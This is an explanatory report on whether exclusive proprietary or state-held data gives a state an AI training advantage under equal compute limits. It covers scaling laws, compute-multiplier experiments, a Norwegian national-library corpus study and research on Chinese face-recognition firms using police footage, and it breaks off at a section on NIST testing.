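# Proprietary and state-held data as a training advantage under equal compute

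## What a data advantage means when computing power is equal

Training an AI model takes computing power (compute), algorithms and data. Proposals to limit AI by treaty mostly target compute because it comes from chips, which few factories can make and inspectors can count. Suppose two states accept a limit that allows each the same number of arithmetic operations for training. Their data may still differ. One may hold the medical records of a billion citizens, decades of results from weapons laboratories, or contracts with publishers that the other cannot get. A data advantage is the extra capability a state gets from such sources when both states use the same number of operations.

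### What training consumes

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the developer feeds the model a very large body of text, split into tokens of roughly three quarters of an English word each, and the model predicts each token from those before it. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. The correct answer is always the next token in the text, so nobody has to label the data, and the developer can use nearly any text.

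Post-training then shapes how the model can use what it has learned. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates worked examples. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This stage uses worked examples, people's ratings of answers, and tasks with checkable results.

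Pretraining uses far more data than post-training. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that Olmo 3 7B, a seven-billion-parameter model whose makers publish their data, was trained on 5.93 trillion tokens in pretraining, 150 billion in an intermediate stage, and 45 billion in post-training. The post-training data is less than 1% of the size of the pretraining data, so a collection too small to matter in pretraining could still be a large part of the data used in post-training.

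How the stages depend on each other is harder to study, since frontier developers seldom publish the details. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied the full sequence on a small scale using chess. They pretrained small models on human games, fine-tuned them on synthetic lines of reasoning, and then applied RL on puzzles with a single right answer. The best share of compute for RL rose with the total budget, from 5% to 32% for a model of 20 million parameters. But models that predicted human games better before RL also scored higher after it, and those pretrained on more tokens improved faster during it. A language model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern. So a model with too little pretraining data seems to remain at a disadvantage after RL, at least at this scale (their largest model had a billion parameters).

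### The cost rule and the scaling law

Developers estimate the compute of a training run with a simple rule, which *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) gives as the common approximation:

C = 6ND

C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Training on each token takes about six operations per parameter, two for the forward pass, which produces the prediction, and four for the backward pass, which computes how each parameter should change. When C is fixed, the product of N and D is also fixed, so a developer who trains a larger model has to train it on less text.

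Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked which choice is best. They trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what a person writes next. A/N^a is the loss added by limited model size, and it shrinks as the size N grows. B/D^b is the loss added by limited data, and it shrinks as the amount of data D grows. A, B, a and b are constants that the experimenters fit to their runs. They concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter.

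"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" compares two models trained with about the same compute. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests because it was trained on more text, not because the text was secret or better.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much missing data raises a model's loss, though the original constants were off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted them and found that Hoffmann's team had stopped its fitting procedure too early. With the corrected constants, the data penalty is 0.132 for Gopher and 0.075 for Chinchilla, and the total loss is about 2.00 and 1.97. A developer who had only Gopher's 300 billion tokens and wanted to match Chinchilla's loss would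 need a model of about 2.2 trillion parameters and nearly seven times Chinchilla's compute. No model of any size could get below about 1.95 on those tokens, because a larger model doesn't reduce the data penalty. These numbers are rough (the standard error on B is more than half of B itself) and assume that the developer uses each token once, but they show why compute can make up for missing data only up to a point.

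In practice, developers want more text than the 20-token rule suggests. The rule minimises loss for a given training budget but doesn't account for the compute needed to run the model afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that many developers train small models far beyond 20 tokens per parameter because small models take less compute to run. Olmo 3 7B was trained on about 850 tokens per parameter in pretraining alone.

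The formula leaves out the content of the text. D is the number of tokens, so a token of advertising counts as much as a token of physics. Subramanyam and Chen (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, added a term for quality and tested it by corrupting training text with measured amounts of noise. With cleaner data, a smaller model could reach the same loss using less compute, while moderate corruption did fairly little harm. Noise is a narrow measure of quality, though, because even a perfectly clean archive of tax returns may be useless for training a model to write software.

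### The compute multiplier

To compare two datasets, researchers train a model on each, compare the models' scores on a common test, and convert the difference into compute. They don't compare losses because each dataset has its own loss floor, E (*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, 2025), so a low loss may only mean that the text was easy to predict.

The compute multiplier is how many times less compute a model needs to reach the same score after a change in data or method. If reaching a score takes 10^24 operations with the usual data and 5 × 10^23 with better data, the multiplier is 2. A state that spends the full 10^24 operations on the better data does about as well as a rival would with 2 × 10^24 on the usual data, provided the multiplier holds at that scale. By the equal-proportion rule, that is like training a model 1.4 times as large on 1.4 times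 as much text.

Researchers find a multiplier by training a series of models on each of two datasets at several compute budgets, plotting score against compute, and measuring how far apart the two curves are at a given score. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment from September 2026, did this with public datasets from 2019 to 2025 and found a multiplier of 12 for the data. Most of that gain came from better selection of pages from the same source, Common Crawl, a free web archive that anyone can download. A large multiplier therefore does not prove an advantage, because a rival may be able to achieve the same gain.

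A multiplier also depends on the test. The same hospital records might help a model a great deal with diagnosis and not at all with programming. Sometimes no finite multiplier exists. If the facts a model needs to reach the required score appear only in unpublished measurements, extra operations on the usual data will not supply them.

### Five kinds of data and three questions

Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives a rough idea of what goes into a frontier model, a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. Anthropic used more than 10 trillion tokens of text. Its sources were public datasets including Common Crawl, pages from its own crawler, commercially licensed works, private datasets from other third parties, chats that users had allowed it to use, scanned or otherwise acquired physical texts, and synthetic data from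 its own and other models. The summary does not break down the total by source, so outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed.

For the question of national advantage, it helps to sort data by who controls the supply:

- Public web data, which anyone can crawl or download.
- State-held data, such as citizens' records, camera footage, laboratory results and classified files. Anthropic's form has no separate heading for it.
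- Proprietary or licensed data, which a company or institution keeps to itself or lets others use under contract. Factory logs, user chats and most recent books belong here.
- Data that people make to order: worked solutions, ratings of answers, and tasks that experts write for pay.
- Data that models make. This covers synthetic text, and also the outputs of a stronger model on which a developer trains a weaker one (distillation).

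The boundaries between types of data are blurry. Hospital records can be state-held or proprietary depending on the country, and people and models often build a set of training tasks together.

Anyone who claims that some dataset gives a state an advantage under equal compute then has three questions to answer.

Proprietary or state-held data gives a developer an advantage if it improves a particular capability. The baseline should be a model already trained on the public web, since every serious developer starts there. The comparison also has to name the capability, because better face recognition is a real gain but little evidence of better general reasoning.

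A data advantage depends partly on whether the rival is shut out of the data. Secrecy, law or an exclusive contract can keep a rival away from a particular collection, but the rival may buy or steal a copy, or may hold a collection of its own that is equally useful for training. Most states, for example, have hospitals that produce patient records.

A developer short of fresh text can use extra compute to train on repeated or paraphrased versions of the text it has, which can replace some of the missing data. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) estimates how much. It measures the effective amount of data as D + ηD′, where D is the amount of fresh text, D′ is the amount of text derived from it by repetition or paraphrase, and η (eta) is the value of a derived token relative to a fresh one, from 0 for no value to 1 for a perfect substitute.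 The paper finds that η falls as derived tokens accumulate, so the gain levels off. Its fitted constants imply that, for a model of 600 million parameters with 20 fresh tokens per parameter, unlimited repetition helps at most as much as adding fresh text about four times the size of the original corpus, and that larger models reach their ceiling sooner. The paper fitted these constants on models of at most 600 million parameters, so it is uncertain whether they apply to frontier models.

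The paper's count of training compute excludes the operations used to write the paraphrases. This is reasonable for a laboratory with machines to spare, but for a state at its treaty limit, every operation used to make substitute data leaves one fewer for training.

### Where the claim came from

In 2018, Kai-Fu Lee, a Chinese venture capitalist and former president of Google China, popularized the idea that one country might win at AI through data. He told a forum that September that if data were oil, China would be Saudi Arabia. According to *China Is to Data What Saudi Arabia Is to Oil* (Gao and Wu, 2018), he based this on China's mobile payments, meal deliveries and shared bicycles, which he said produced dozens of times as much data as their American counterparts. He expected China to catch up with the United States in AI technology within five years.

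The best-known reply, Matt Sheehan's *Much Ado About Data* (2019), came the next summer from MacroPolo, then the think tank of the Paulson Institute in Chicago. It compares data to labour because a country with many workers may still lack the right skills or have them in the wrong places. Sheehan split data into five dimensions and judged the two countries on each.

| Dimension | What it covers | Ahead in 2019 |
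|---|---|---|
| Quantity | How many users the data comes from | Roughly tied |
| Depth | How many sides of each user's behaviour it captures | China |
| Quality | Accuracy, and storage in consistent, readable form | United States |
| Diversity | The range of people, languages and places | United States |
| Access | Whether firms and officials can use data from public spaces | China |

The tie on quantity surprised people who had only looked at population. WeChat, China's main messaging service, had 1.1 billion users, nearly all of them Chinese, while Facebook had 2.3 billion worldwide. Sheehan called the scores a relatively subjective snapshot, and they were not based on measurements of any model.

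Both Lee and Sheehan were writing mainly about narrow systems, such as those for shopping recommendations, face recognition and machine translation. A system that recommends meals learns from records of meals, so the country with more deliveries has more of the right data. A general language model gets most of its ability from text, and records of billions of bicycle trips do not obviously help it reason about law or chemistry. The oil comparison also fits badly because oil is much the same everywhere and can be burned only once, whereas a developer can copy a dataset and train on it repeatedly, but may find it worthless for the next task.

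### Three present views

Governments now tend to describe the data they hold as a strategic asset. The Trump administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* called high-quality data a "national strategic asset", warned that adversaries had raced ahead in amassing scientific data, and set the goal of building the world's largest and best scientific datasets for AI. Four months later, an executive order printed in the Federal Register (2025) described federal scientific datasets as already the world's largest such collection and ordered their use in training scientific models. China has gone further in law and economic policy by formally treating data as a "factor of production". The Trivium China Podcast contrasts Beijing's effort to unlock the economic value of data with Washington's tendency to treat data as a national security matter. People who consider state-held data a strategic asset point to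 records that took decades and a great deal of public money to produce, and that no rival could quickly collect again. Their case is strongest for scientific models, which need measurements that the web does not contain.

Sceptics answer that such holdings matter little outside their own field. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, examined the supposed Chinese data advantage in military AI and concluded that comparing total amounts of data is misleading. It found that the advantage goes to whichever country first has clean, labelled data ready for a given application, and that commercial data transfers poorly to military uses. Samm Sacks, a specialist in China's digital economy at the think tank New America, told the South China Morning Post, in *Think China's data is an unbeatable AI advantage?*, that the supposed advantage was a myth that also served as an argument against privacy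 laws in the United States. Neither CSET nor Sacks was discussing today's general models, but their reasoning applies to these models too. If police footage does not help to steer a missile, it is unlikely to help a model prove theorems. The argument is weakest for post-training, where small, specialised collections can matter more than their size suggests.

Others think the advantage lies in the ability to produce data rather than in existing stocks. Beren Millidge's essay *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that better data has contributed far more than most of the algorithmic improvements of recent years. Anson Ho of the research institute Epoch AI largely agrees in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026). Ho notes that developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text aimed at particular tasks, and that OpenAI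 and Anthropic spend billions on data, including simulated workplaces for RL. But Ho is not certain that the numbers support the argument, and gives part of the credit to a few algorithmic changes whose benefits grow with compute. Sheehan's 2019 MacroPolo paper ends with AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that generated its own training games, and suggests that similar methods could make collected data less valuable and chips and researchers more valuable. If this view is right, a state gains little from a vast archive when it has few people able to turn it into training material, and a state with no special archive can pull ahead by paying experts and running models to write the data it lacks. Running those models also takes chips, which a treaty might count.

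## Experiments that fix the compute and change the data

The September 2026 experiment that gave data a multiplier of 12 is the most direct test so far of how much a model gains from better text when compute stays the same. The experiment used one published recipe and one public corpus from each year from 2019 to 2025, and combined every recipe with every corpus to make 49 pairs. A recipe is everything about training except the text, including the architecture, the optimiser (the rule for adjusting the parameters) and settings such as the learning rate.

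### Seven recipes and seven corpora

The oldest recipe was GPT-2's, which OpenAI published in 2019, and the newest was that of OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The oldest corpus, OpenWebText, has about nine billion tokens from pages linked in upvoted Reddit posts. The newest, UltraFineWeb, comes from crawls of the whole web. Its makers trained a classifier to predict which pages would improve a model and kept those that scored well.

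The experimenters trained at five budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 operations. At each budget they tried several model sizes, picked the one that best predicted unseen text from its own corpus, and scored it on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks. By the 20-token rule, the largest budget is enough to train a model of about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens. Even OpenWebText has more tokens than that, so the experiment compares the content of the corpora and barely tests the effect of their size.

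To calculate the multiplier, the experimenters took the score that models trained on the older corpus reached at a given compute budget and found the smallest budget at which models trained on the newer corpus matched it. With the newest text, about 8.3 × 10^17 operations matched 10^19 on the oldest. For each point on these curves, they trained at least three models from different random starts, because the scores of such small models vary widely between runs. They measured the gain from newer recipes in the same way.

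| What changes | Multiplier, 2019 to 2025 | Multiplier per year |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 12.0 | 1.51 |
| Recipe | 3.7 | 1.24 |
| Both together | about 15 | 1.57 |

The 15 in the last row is the yearly figure compounded over six years. If the two gains multiplied, the total would be about 44, so they evidently overlap when measured in compute. In test scores, they come much closer to adding up. The experimenters trained all 49 pairs once at 3.16 × 10^18 operations, and a formula that adds points for the recipe to points for the corpus explained 88% of the variance in the scores. The other 12% is noise and real interaction. A developer with an old recipe would therefore still get most of the benefit of a new corpus.

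The Pile, one of the middle corpora, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. It combines 22 hand-picked sources, including medical and physics papers, computer code, court opinions, patents and parliamentary debates, which makes it the corpus in the grid most like a set of specialist archives. The experimenters suspect that little of this material helps with multiple-choice questions in ordinary web English. The Pile's exact multiplier is uncertain because they had to extrapolate the curve, but the result suggests that training on an unusual archive doesn't necessarily make a model better in general. The Pile might well beat OpenWebText on a test of patent law.

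### Data progress and algorithmic progress

Beren Millidge had proposed almost exactly this experiment in 2025 and bet that the datasets would make the bigger difference. Millidge's essay argues from experience and has no measurements. Its main example is Qwen3, a Chinese model with nearly the same architecture and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2 but far better results. Millidge credits the training text, which is larger and much closer to the tasks that people test models on. Labs rarely train a new large model on old text, so observers tend to attribute the gain to scale or clever algorithms. Millidge also expects Llama 2 to answer questions about obscure forum posts from 2008 better than Qwen3, but no benchmark covers them. In this argument, "better" data means data that resembles the test, and the OLMES scores don't rule out that reading.

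In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined which changes to the training recipe could explain an earlier estimate that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They undid the improvements in a small Transformer (the architecture behind nearly all current language models) one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. At this small scale, going from the LSTM, the standard architecture before 2017, to a modern Transformer made training only 7.9 times more efficient. They then trained both architectures at several sizes and found that the Transformer's lead grows with compute. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for a notable model's budget in 2023, they estimated a gain of 352 times from the switch to Transformers alone and 3,360 times from all the changes together.

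This fits the grid fairly well for small models. Gundlach and colleagues found that four standard changes to the Transformer since 2017 together gave a gain of about 1.33 times, and the grid's 3.7 for newer recipes is also modest. But the grid starts with GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, so it leaves out the largest change in the recipe, the move to the Transformer itself. Its ratio of roughly three to one in favour of data holds for the six years it covers and for very small models. The recipe would probably matter more than the data if the comparison started in 2012 and used 2023 compute budgets.

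The paper can't show how much data contributed. Better data selection could help explain the 6.5-fold gap between its total of 3,360 and 22,000, but so could tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens), many small inventions, and error in the extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues trained every model on the same corpus and measured loss, which may hardly change when a developer picks text that helps with exam questions. One of the researchers has since stressed that the gap is not an estimate of data's share. The extrapolation error could be large. When they changed the difference between the two architectures' scaling exponents by 25% in either direction, using the more cautious of two methods, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The first version of the paper had put the total at 6,930.

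Critics added that the team tested about half a dozen improvements, while recent open models such as DeepSeek-V3 contain dozens, and that one new optimiser, Muon, may alone provide a factor of two. The reply was that most of these came after 2023, where the study stops. The grid is open to a similar complaint, because much work on recipes has gone into keeping very large runs stable and thousands of chips busy. That work produces almost no multiplier in a small experiment, but a large run would fail without it.

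Estimates based on released models are even less precise. In the essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho collected estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls, and their ranges together span about 1.1 to 300 times a year. Ho's own best guess, which includes post-training, is 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Such estimates need each model's release date, training compute and capability, and developers often keep the compute secret. With so few data points, the results can be absurd. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 with similar performance and about a fifth of the compute. Taken literally, this means the compute needed falls by a factor of 5^12 a year. Statistical models also tend to assume that every lab has equally good algorithms and data at any given time. Correcting for this could make the rate in one of Ho's earlier estimates up to nine times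 slower.

Ho credits data with a good part of this speed for two reasons. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 are almost six years apart, so at tenfold a year the later model would be a million times more efficient, and Ho doubts that their architectures differ enough to explain that. Capabilities also rose in the year before the essay, although training compute grew little. Better data explains this more easily than inventions that help only at scale. Ho is also wary of Gundlach's extrapolation because it extends results from under 10^18 operations by about five orders of magnitude.

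The grid's combined rate of 1.57 a year is well below 3, the lowest central estimate in Ho's table. The experimenters attribute the gap to the small scale, the use of a single tokenizer throughout, and their choice of benchmark and of one corpus and recipe for each year. Nobody yet has a reliable figure for data's share of overall AI progress. For two states with equal compute, that share matters less than the multiplier on the data they could use and whether that multiplier would hold for a model of useful size.

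### Whether the gain lasts at scale

The grid paper suggests that its data gains could shrink in larger models, for two reasons. A model with 290 million parameters has little capacity, and spam uses some of it up, whereas a much larger model may absorb the spam and still learn from the good pages. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a developer with a lot of compute has to repeat it many times.

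*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) had already found this pattern in models that link images with text. The strictest filter gave the best models when compute was low. With far more compute, looser filters gave better models because repeating the limited stock of good examples had stopped helping.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* reports results from more than 500 models trained with 10^19 to 10^22 operations, up to a thousand times the grid's largest compute budget. The researchers took example questions from ten benchmarks, ranked ten million web documents by their similarity to those questions, trained a simple classifier to imitate the ranking, and kept the top tenth of the text. The multiplier was 4.7 over the same pool without this selection and between 1.8 and 2.8 over the best existing filters. Choosing data therefore still helps at 10^22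 operations, but the gain depends heavily on the test. The multiplier was 10.4 on ARC-Easy, a set of simple school science questions, and 1.8 on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. An average over easy benchmarks, such as the one behind the grid's 12, may therefore overstate the benefit of better data.

The same experiments support Millidge's suspicion about tests. The models whose training data resembled the ten benchmarks ranked first on those ten but third on 39 others, behind models trained on text chosen by an ordinary quality filter. Larger models did best with looser selection. The best share of text to keep rose from 3% at 10^20 operations to about 30% at 10^23.

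Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, asked what happens when compute is not a constraint. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept 2.1% of it. They then trained models of several sizes repeatedly on each version until the results levelled off or the compute ran out. At 15 million parameters, models trained on the raw sample did worse than those trained on most of the filtered versions, however long training lasted, but at 330 million or more they eventually did better than those trained on any of the five. Even adding pages with their words in random order helped the larger models, presumably because words such as "France" and "Paris" still appear together.

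Filters are still useful in practice. Mohri and colleagues estimate that the full crawl of 240 trillion tokens would overtake RefinedWeb, a standard filtered corpus, at about 10^30 operations, nearly 80 million times the 2023 budget in Gundlach's extrapolation. They also had to scale up from samples of at most ten billion tokens to reach that estimate. But the direction of the result matters for the contest between states, because a tight limit on training compute would make compute scarce relative to text and so reward skill in choosing the best pages, while a loose limit would reward owning more text.

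### Choosing data and owning it

The text in the filtering experiments on language models, like most of the grid's corpora, came from Common Crawl, so none of these experiments gave one developer text that another could not download. They measured skill in extracting text cleanly from web pages, removing duplicates, and deciding what to keep. Two states with identical data could differ widely in this skill. The twelvefold gain is evidence about the effect of such a difference, but not about the advantage a private archive would give one of two equally skilled states.

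A lead in selection can still be a large advantage. By the grid's yearly figure, a state whose data work was a year behind would need about 1.5 times as much compute to keep up, and one six years behind would need 12 times as much. The lead is hard to keep, though, because anyone can download UltraFineWeb, and a rival who can't see a leading lab's private filter may do as well with a different one. In the benchmark-matching experiments, two selection methods produced almost equal scores although only 32% of their top-ranked documents were the same. AI systems could also speed up selection research, since much of it consists of proposing a filter, training small models on the result and comparing scores.

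Public datasets also contain much information that pretraining evidently leaves unused. In *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025) let trained models look up passages from standard, mostly open pretraining datasets while answering questions. On MMLU, a broad exam of school and university subjects, this improved accuracy about as much as a fivefold increase in pretraining compute would have. However, looking up passages takes extra compute each time the model answers.

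A proper test of whether exclusive data gives an advantage would start with two copies of a model already trained on the public web. One copy would train further on a collection that outsiders cannot get, and the other would train on more public text using the same compute. No published experiment appears to have done this with a frontier model, and the smaller experiments that come close each lack some part of this design.

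*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) started with a seven-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens of public web text. The researchers trained separate modules on seven collections, including news, computer code, mathematics and Reddit posts, and joined them to the original model. The average score over 31 tasks rose from 42.4 to 52.4. The gains were largest where a collection matched the task: mathematics rose from 8.2 to 48.5 and coding from 1.1 to 17.2, while MMLU rose only from 55.9 to 60.4. But the combined model had much more training than the original and used 20 billion parameters at a time, compared with seven billion. Most of the "closed" collections were also stand-ins that the researchers had assembled from accessible sources. Reddit, which restricted access to its posts in 2023, was an exception, and the module trained on it alone did worse than the public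 model on most tests.

*The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) is the closest match, because it used a state collection and held compute fixed. The National Library of Norway has digitised almost every book in Norwegian and about 85% of the country's newspapers, largely through the law that obliges publishers to deposit copies. At the culture ministry's request, the library and two universities built a corpus of 40 billion words without the publishers' protected books and newspapers, and another of 82 billion words with them. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on each corpus, using the same settings and 256 billion tokens each, or roughly 10^22 operations per model. Across 28 tasks in Norwegian, the model trained with the protected text did 6.73% better on average.

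Then they repeated the comparison starting from the finished weights of Mistral 7B, which its French developer had trained mainly on English. The models trained on the two corpora now differed very little, and the researchers left open whether the difference was statistically significant. This second comparison is more relevant to a government trying to value its archives. A national library's worth of closed text seems to have added little, even in the nation's own language, to a model already trained on a wide range of text. Fine-tuning on nearly 5,000 instructions also appeared to narrow the gap between the models trained from scratch.

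This result isn't conclusive. Mistral doesn't disclose its training data, which may already have contained similar Norwegian text, and a model of seven billion parameters may have had little capacity to learn more. Part of the 6.73% gain may also come from having more fresh text of any kind, because the larger corpus also contained more foreign-language text, and the models read the smaller corpus about three times and the larger one about twice. With only one model size and one budget, nobody can convert the result into a compute multiplier.

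A less controlled comparison points the other way. In the online debate over Gundlach's paper, one participant noted that DeepMind's Gopher models from 2021 matched the Cerebras-GPT and Pythia models from 2023 on a test of common sense, with about a tenth of the compute. Cerebras-GPT and Pythia trained on the Pile. Gopher's private corpus had about 20 times as much text from books, and another participant suggested that this was the cause. The books may explain the result, but DeepMind may also have tuned its models better. Separating the two explanations would require training models with the same recipe, with and without the books, and a company that owns such a library has little reason to publish the results.

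## Police video and face recognition in China

Economists have studied the value of exclusive data by looking at companies that gained access to police video. China has more than half of the world's roughly one billion surveillance cameras, according to Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes’ AI Innovation Advantage*, and its police hire private firms to recognise the faces in the footage. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) asked whether these firms then produce more software for commercial customers. Their study is the best evidence so far that state-held data helps companies, although it counts software products and doesn't measure model quality.

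### Firms, contracts and cameras

The economists used business databases to identify 7,837 Chinese firms that make face-recognition software. They then searched for these firms in nearly three million government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 matches, involving 1,095 firms. Their main comparison uses the 919 firms whose first contract came from a public security agency, a category that covers the police, border control and some city surveillance offices.

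To measure output, they used a government register in which Chinese firms must record new software and major upgrades. They labelled 13,000 products by hand and trained a small neural network to sort the rest by intended customer. A system for monitoring main roads, for example, counted as government software, and one for recognising shoppers counted as commercial. Products whose descriptions named no clear customer counted as neither.

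The contracts don't state how much footage a firm received, so the economists estimated it from the number of police cameras per resident. They used 5,837 purchase contracts to count the high-resolution cameras each prefecture (the level of government below a province) had bought by the date a firm signed. They called a contract data-rich if the prefecture was above the median for cameras per resident and data-scarce if it was below. By this measure, 387 firms started with a data-rich contract and 532 with a data-scarce one. The amounts can be large. In 2018, for example, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images.

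### The triple-difference comparison

A police contract brings a firm money and prestige as well as footage, so a rise in output after signing doesn't show that the footage caused it. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared each firm's output before and after its first contract, removed the growth common to all the firms in the same period, and then checked whether the remaining rise was larger after data-rich contracts than after data-scarce ones. Economists call this a triple-difference design. The equation is:

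y_it = Σ β1_T · T_it · Data_i + Σ β2_T · T_it + α_t + γ_i + ε_it

Here y_it is the total number of commercial products that firm i has released by half-year t. T_it counts the half-years before or after the firm's first contract, and the sums run over these half-years. Data_i is 1 for a data-rich contract and 0 for a data-scarce one. The term α_t accounts for whatever affects all firms in a given half-year, γ_i accounts for permanent differences between firms, and ε_it is the error. β2 tracks output before and after a data-scarce contract, and β1, the coefficient of interest, is the extra output that comes with a data-rich one.

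The estimates three years after signing, in products per firm, are:

| Type of software | Rise after a data-scarce contract | Extra rise after a data-rich contract | Standard error of the extra rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | 5.8 | 1.9 | 0.55 |
| Government | 5.6 | 2.9 | 0.64 |

The 1.9 extra commercial products are a 20.2% increase over what firms had released before their first contract. The paper reports a 51.9% increase in government software, but its summary table lists an average of 7.8 government products before the contract, which would make the increase about 37%.

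Firms with data-scarce contracts also grew a great deal. A firm with a data-rich contract released about 7.7 more commercial products in three years, but only a quarter of that increase is associated with more cameras. The rest may come from the contract itself, from the smaller amount of footage that every firm with a contract received, or from growth that would have happened anyway. The increase associated with more cameras also fluctuated, from 1.0 products after one year to 0.5 after eighteen months, so the three-year figure is only a rough estimate.

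### Sharing data between police and shops

To explain the result, Beraja and colleagues propose that a firm can use the same data twice. It can train an algorithm to follow faces across police video feeds, then use the footage or the trained algorithm to build a product that recognises returning customers in a shop. David Yang, one of the three economists, called this "algorithm spillover" in Harvard Magazine. Police contracts could still have reduced a firm's commercial output by taking engineers' time away from commercial software, but the result suggests that the gain from sharing was larger than this loss.

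The paper does not distinguish between sharing data and sharing the algorithm trained on it. The difference matters to a government that wants to keep its data from spreading, because a rule against copying police footage would achieve little if the firm could keep the trained algorithm.

Firms might also have benefited from learning to handle very large datasets. Those with data-rich contracts released more software for storing, moving and managing data. To test whether this learning could explain the whole effect, the economists controlled for each firm's earlier output of such software, which they used as a proxy for how much the firm stood to gain from it. The estimate for commercial software barely changed. They concluded that the data had an important direct effect, but they inferred this from product counts and never observed a firm reusing police footage.

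They also tested several explanations that have nothing to do with data:

- Capital and markets. Data-rich contracts might be worth more money or come from richer places, or they might involve different work. The economists controlled for the value of the contract, the prefecture's income per person and the wording of the contract.
- Reputation. Winning a police contract might attract investors and customers. They looked only at subsidiaries whose parent company already had a government contract through another subsidiary, since one more contract would reveal little about the quality of such a group.
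- Political ties. They dropped contracts with Beijing and Shanghai, and in a separate test kept only firms whose first contract was outside their home province.
- Stronger firms. Winners of data-rich contracts were older and had already released more software (27 products on average, against 21). The economists controlled for age, capital, funding rounds and earlier output, and found no significant difference in growth between the two groups before they signed.

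The effect held in all of these tests, and also when they counted only major releases or only video-based face recognition, which needs the most data.

### Bombardini's objections

In *Discussion of Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2021)*, the economist Matilde Bombardini (2021) praised the data collection in a 2021 draft of the study but was puzzled by its use of cameras per person to measure data. She imagined that Harbin, with 10.6 million people, had 100,000 cameras and that Daqing, with 2.9 million, had 50,000. The measure would rank Daqing as richer in data, although Harbin would have twice as many cameras and more people walking past them. Bombardini would have multiplied cameras by population instead.

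The published paper defends its use of cameras per person on the ground that a dense network records the same faces many times, which makes the footage better for training. It also reports that the results hold with a simple count of cameras. This answers most of the objection, although Bombardini suggested a different measure.

Bombardini could think of only one rival explanation that the draft had left open, which was that police forces with many cameras might be better at picking firms that are about to grow. The similar growth before signing and the controls for past performance make this less likely but can't exclude it, because a police department may know about a promising product that hasn't yet appeared in any register. Bombardini also wanted to compare firms only within the same province, to rule out that poorer provinces were catching up. The tests that drop Beijing, Shanghai and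 home provinces address political ties and don't quite rule this out.

Bombardini also thought the effect in the draft was very large. The draft had found roughly one extra product of each kind, on an average of ten, which Bombardini compared to the expected effect of a 10% subsidy. The published estimates are two to three times as high, so they evidently depend on choices that changed between the versions. In the draft, government and commercial software also rose by almost the same amount at the same time, as if firms could transfer everything at once. Bombardini proposed checking products that police footage should help less, such as medical AI, where the effect ought to be smaller. The published paper does not include this check, which would have been a good test of the proposed mechanism.

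Bombardini had asked whether police forces with more data pay less for the same work, as would be expected if firms value the data. In the published version, Beraja and colleagues report that more firms bid for data-rich contracts and that their bids are lower.

### From product counts to equal compute

A firm can release several products built on the same mediocre algorithm, so a rise in the number of products is weak evidence of a better model. The neural network that sorted products by customer was also correct in only about 72% of test cases, and any police product it labelled as commercial would make the spillover look larger than it was. Such mislabelling probably does not explain much of the effect, because the economists set the network to be cautious about the commercial label and got similar results when they made it stricter still.

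Nobody recorded how much compute the firms used. A firm that receives more video needs more chips to train on it, and the value of its contracts only roughly indicates its spending on chips. Some of the extra output may therefore come from extra compute, and the figure of 1.9 products cannot be converted into a compute multiplier.

The study also compares Chinese firms only with each other. It supports the claim that more police footage helped some of them more than others. Whether China as a whole gained an advantage also depends on what foreign firms could achieve without this footage. The best evidence on that is a series of accuracy tests run by the US government.

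### Whether Chinese firms led, and for how long

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face-recognition algorithms from any developer that submits one, using photographs it keeps private. In the 1:1 test, the algorithm decides whether two photographs show the same person. In the 1:N test, it searches for one face in a database that can contain millions. NIST doesn't know what data or how much compute went into an algorithm, so the rankings can show which developers were ahead but not why.

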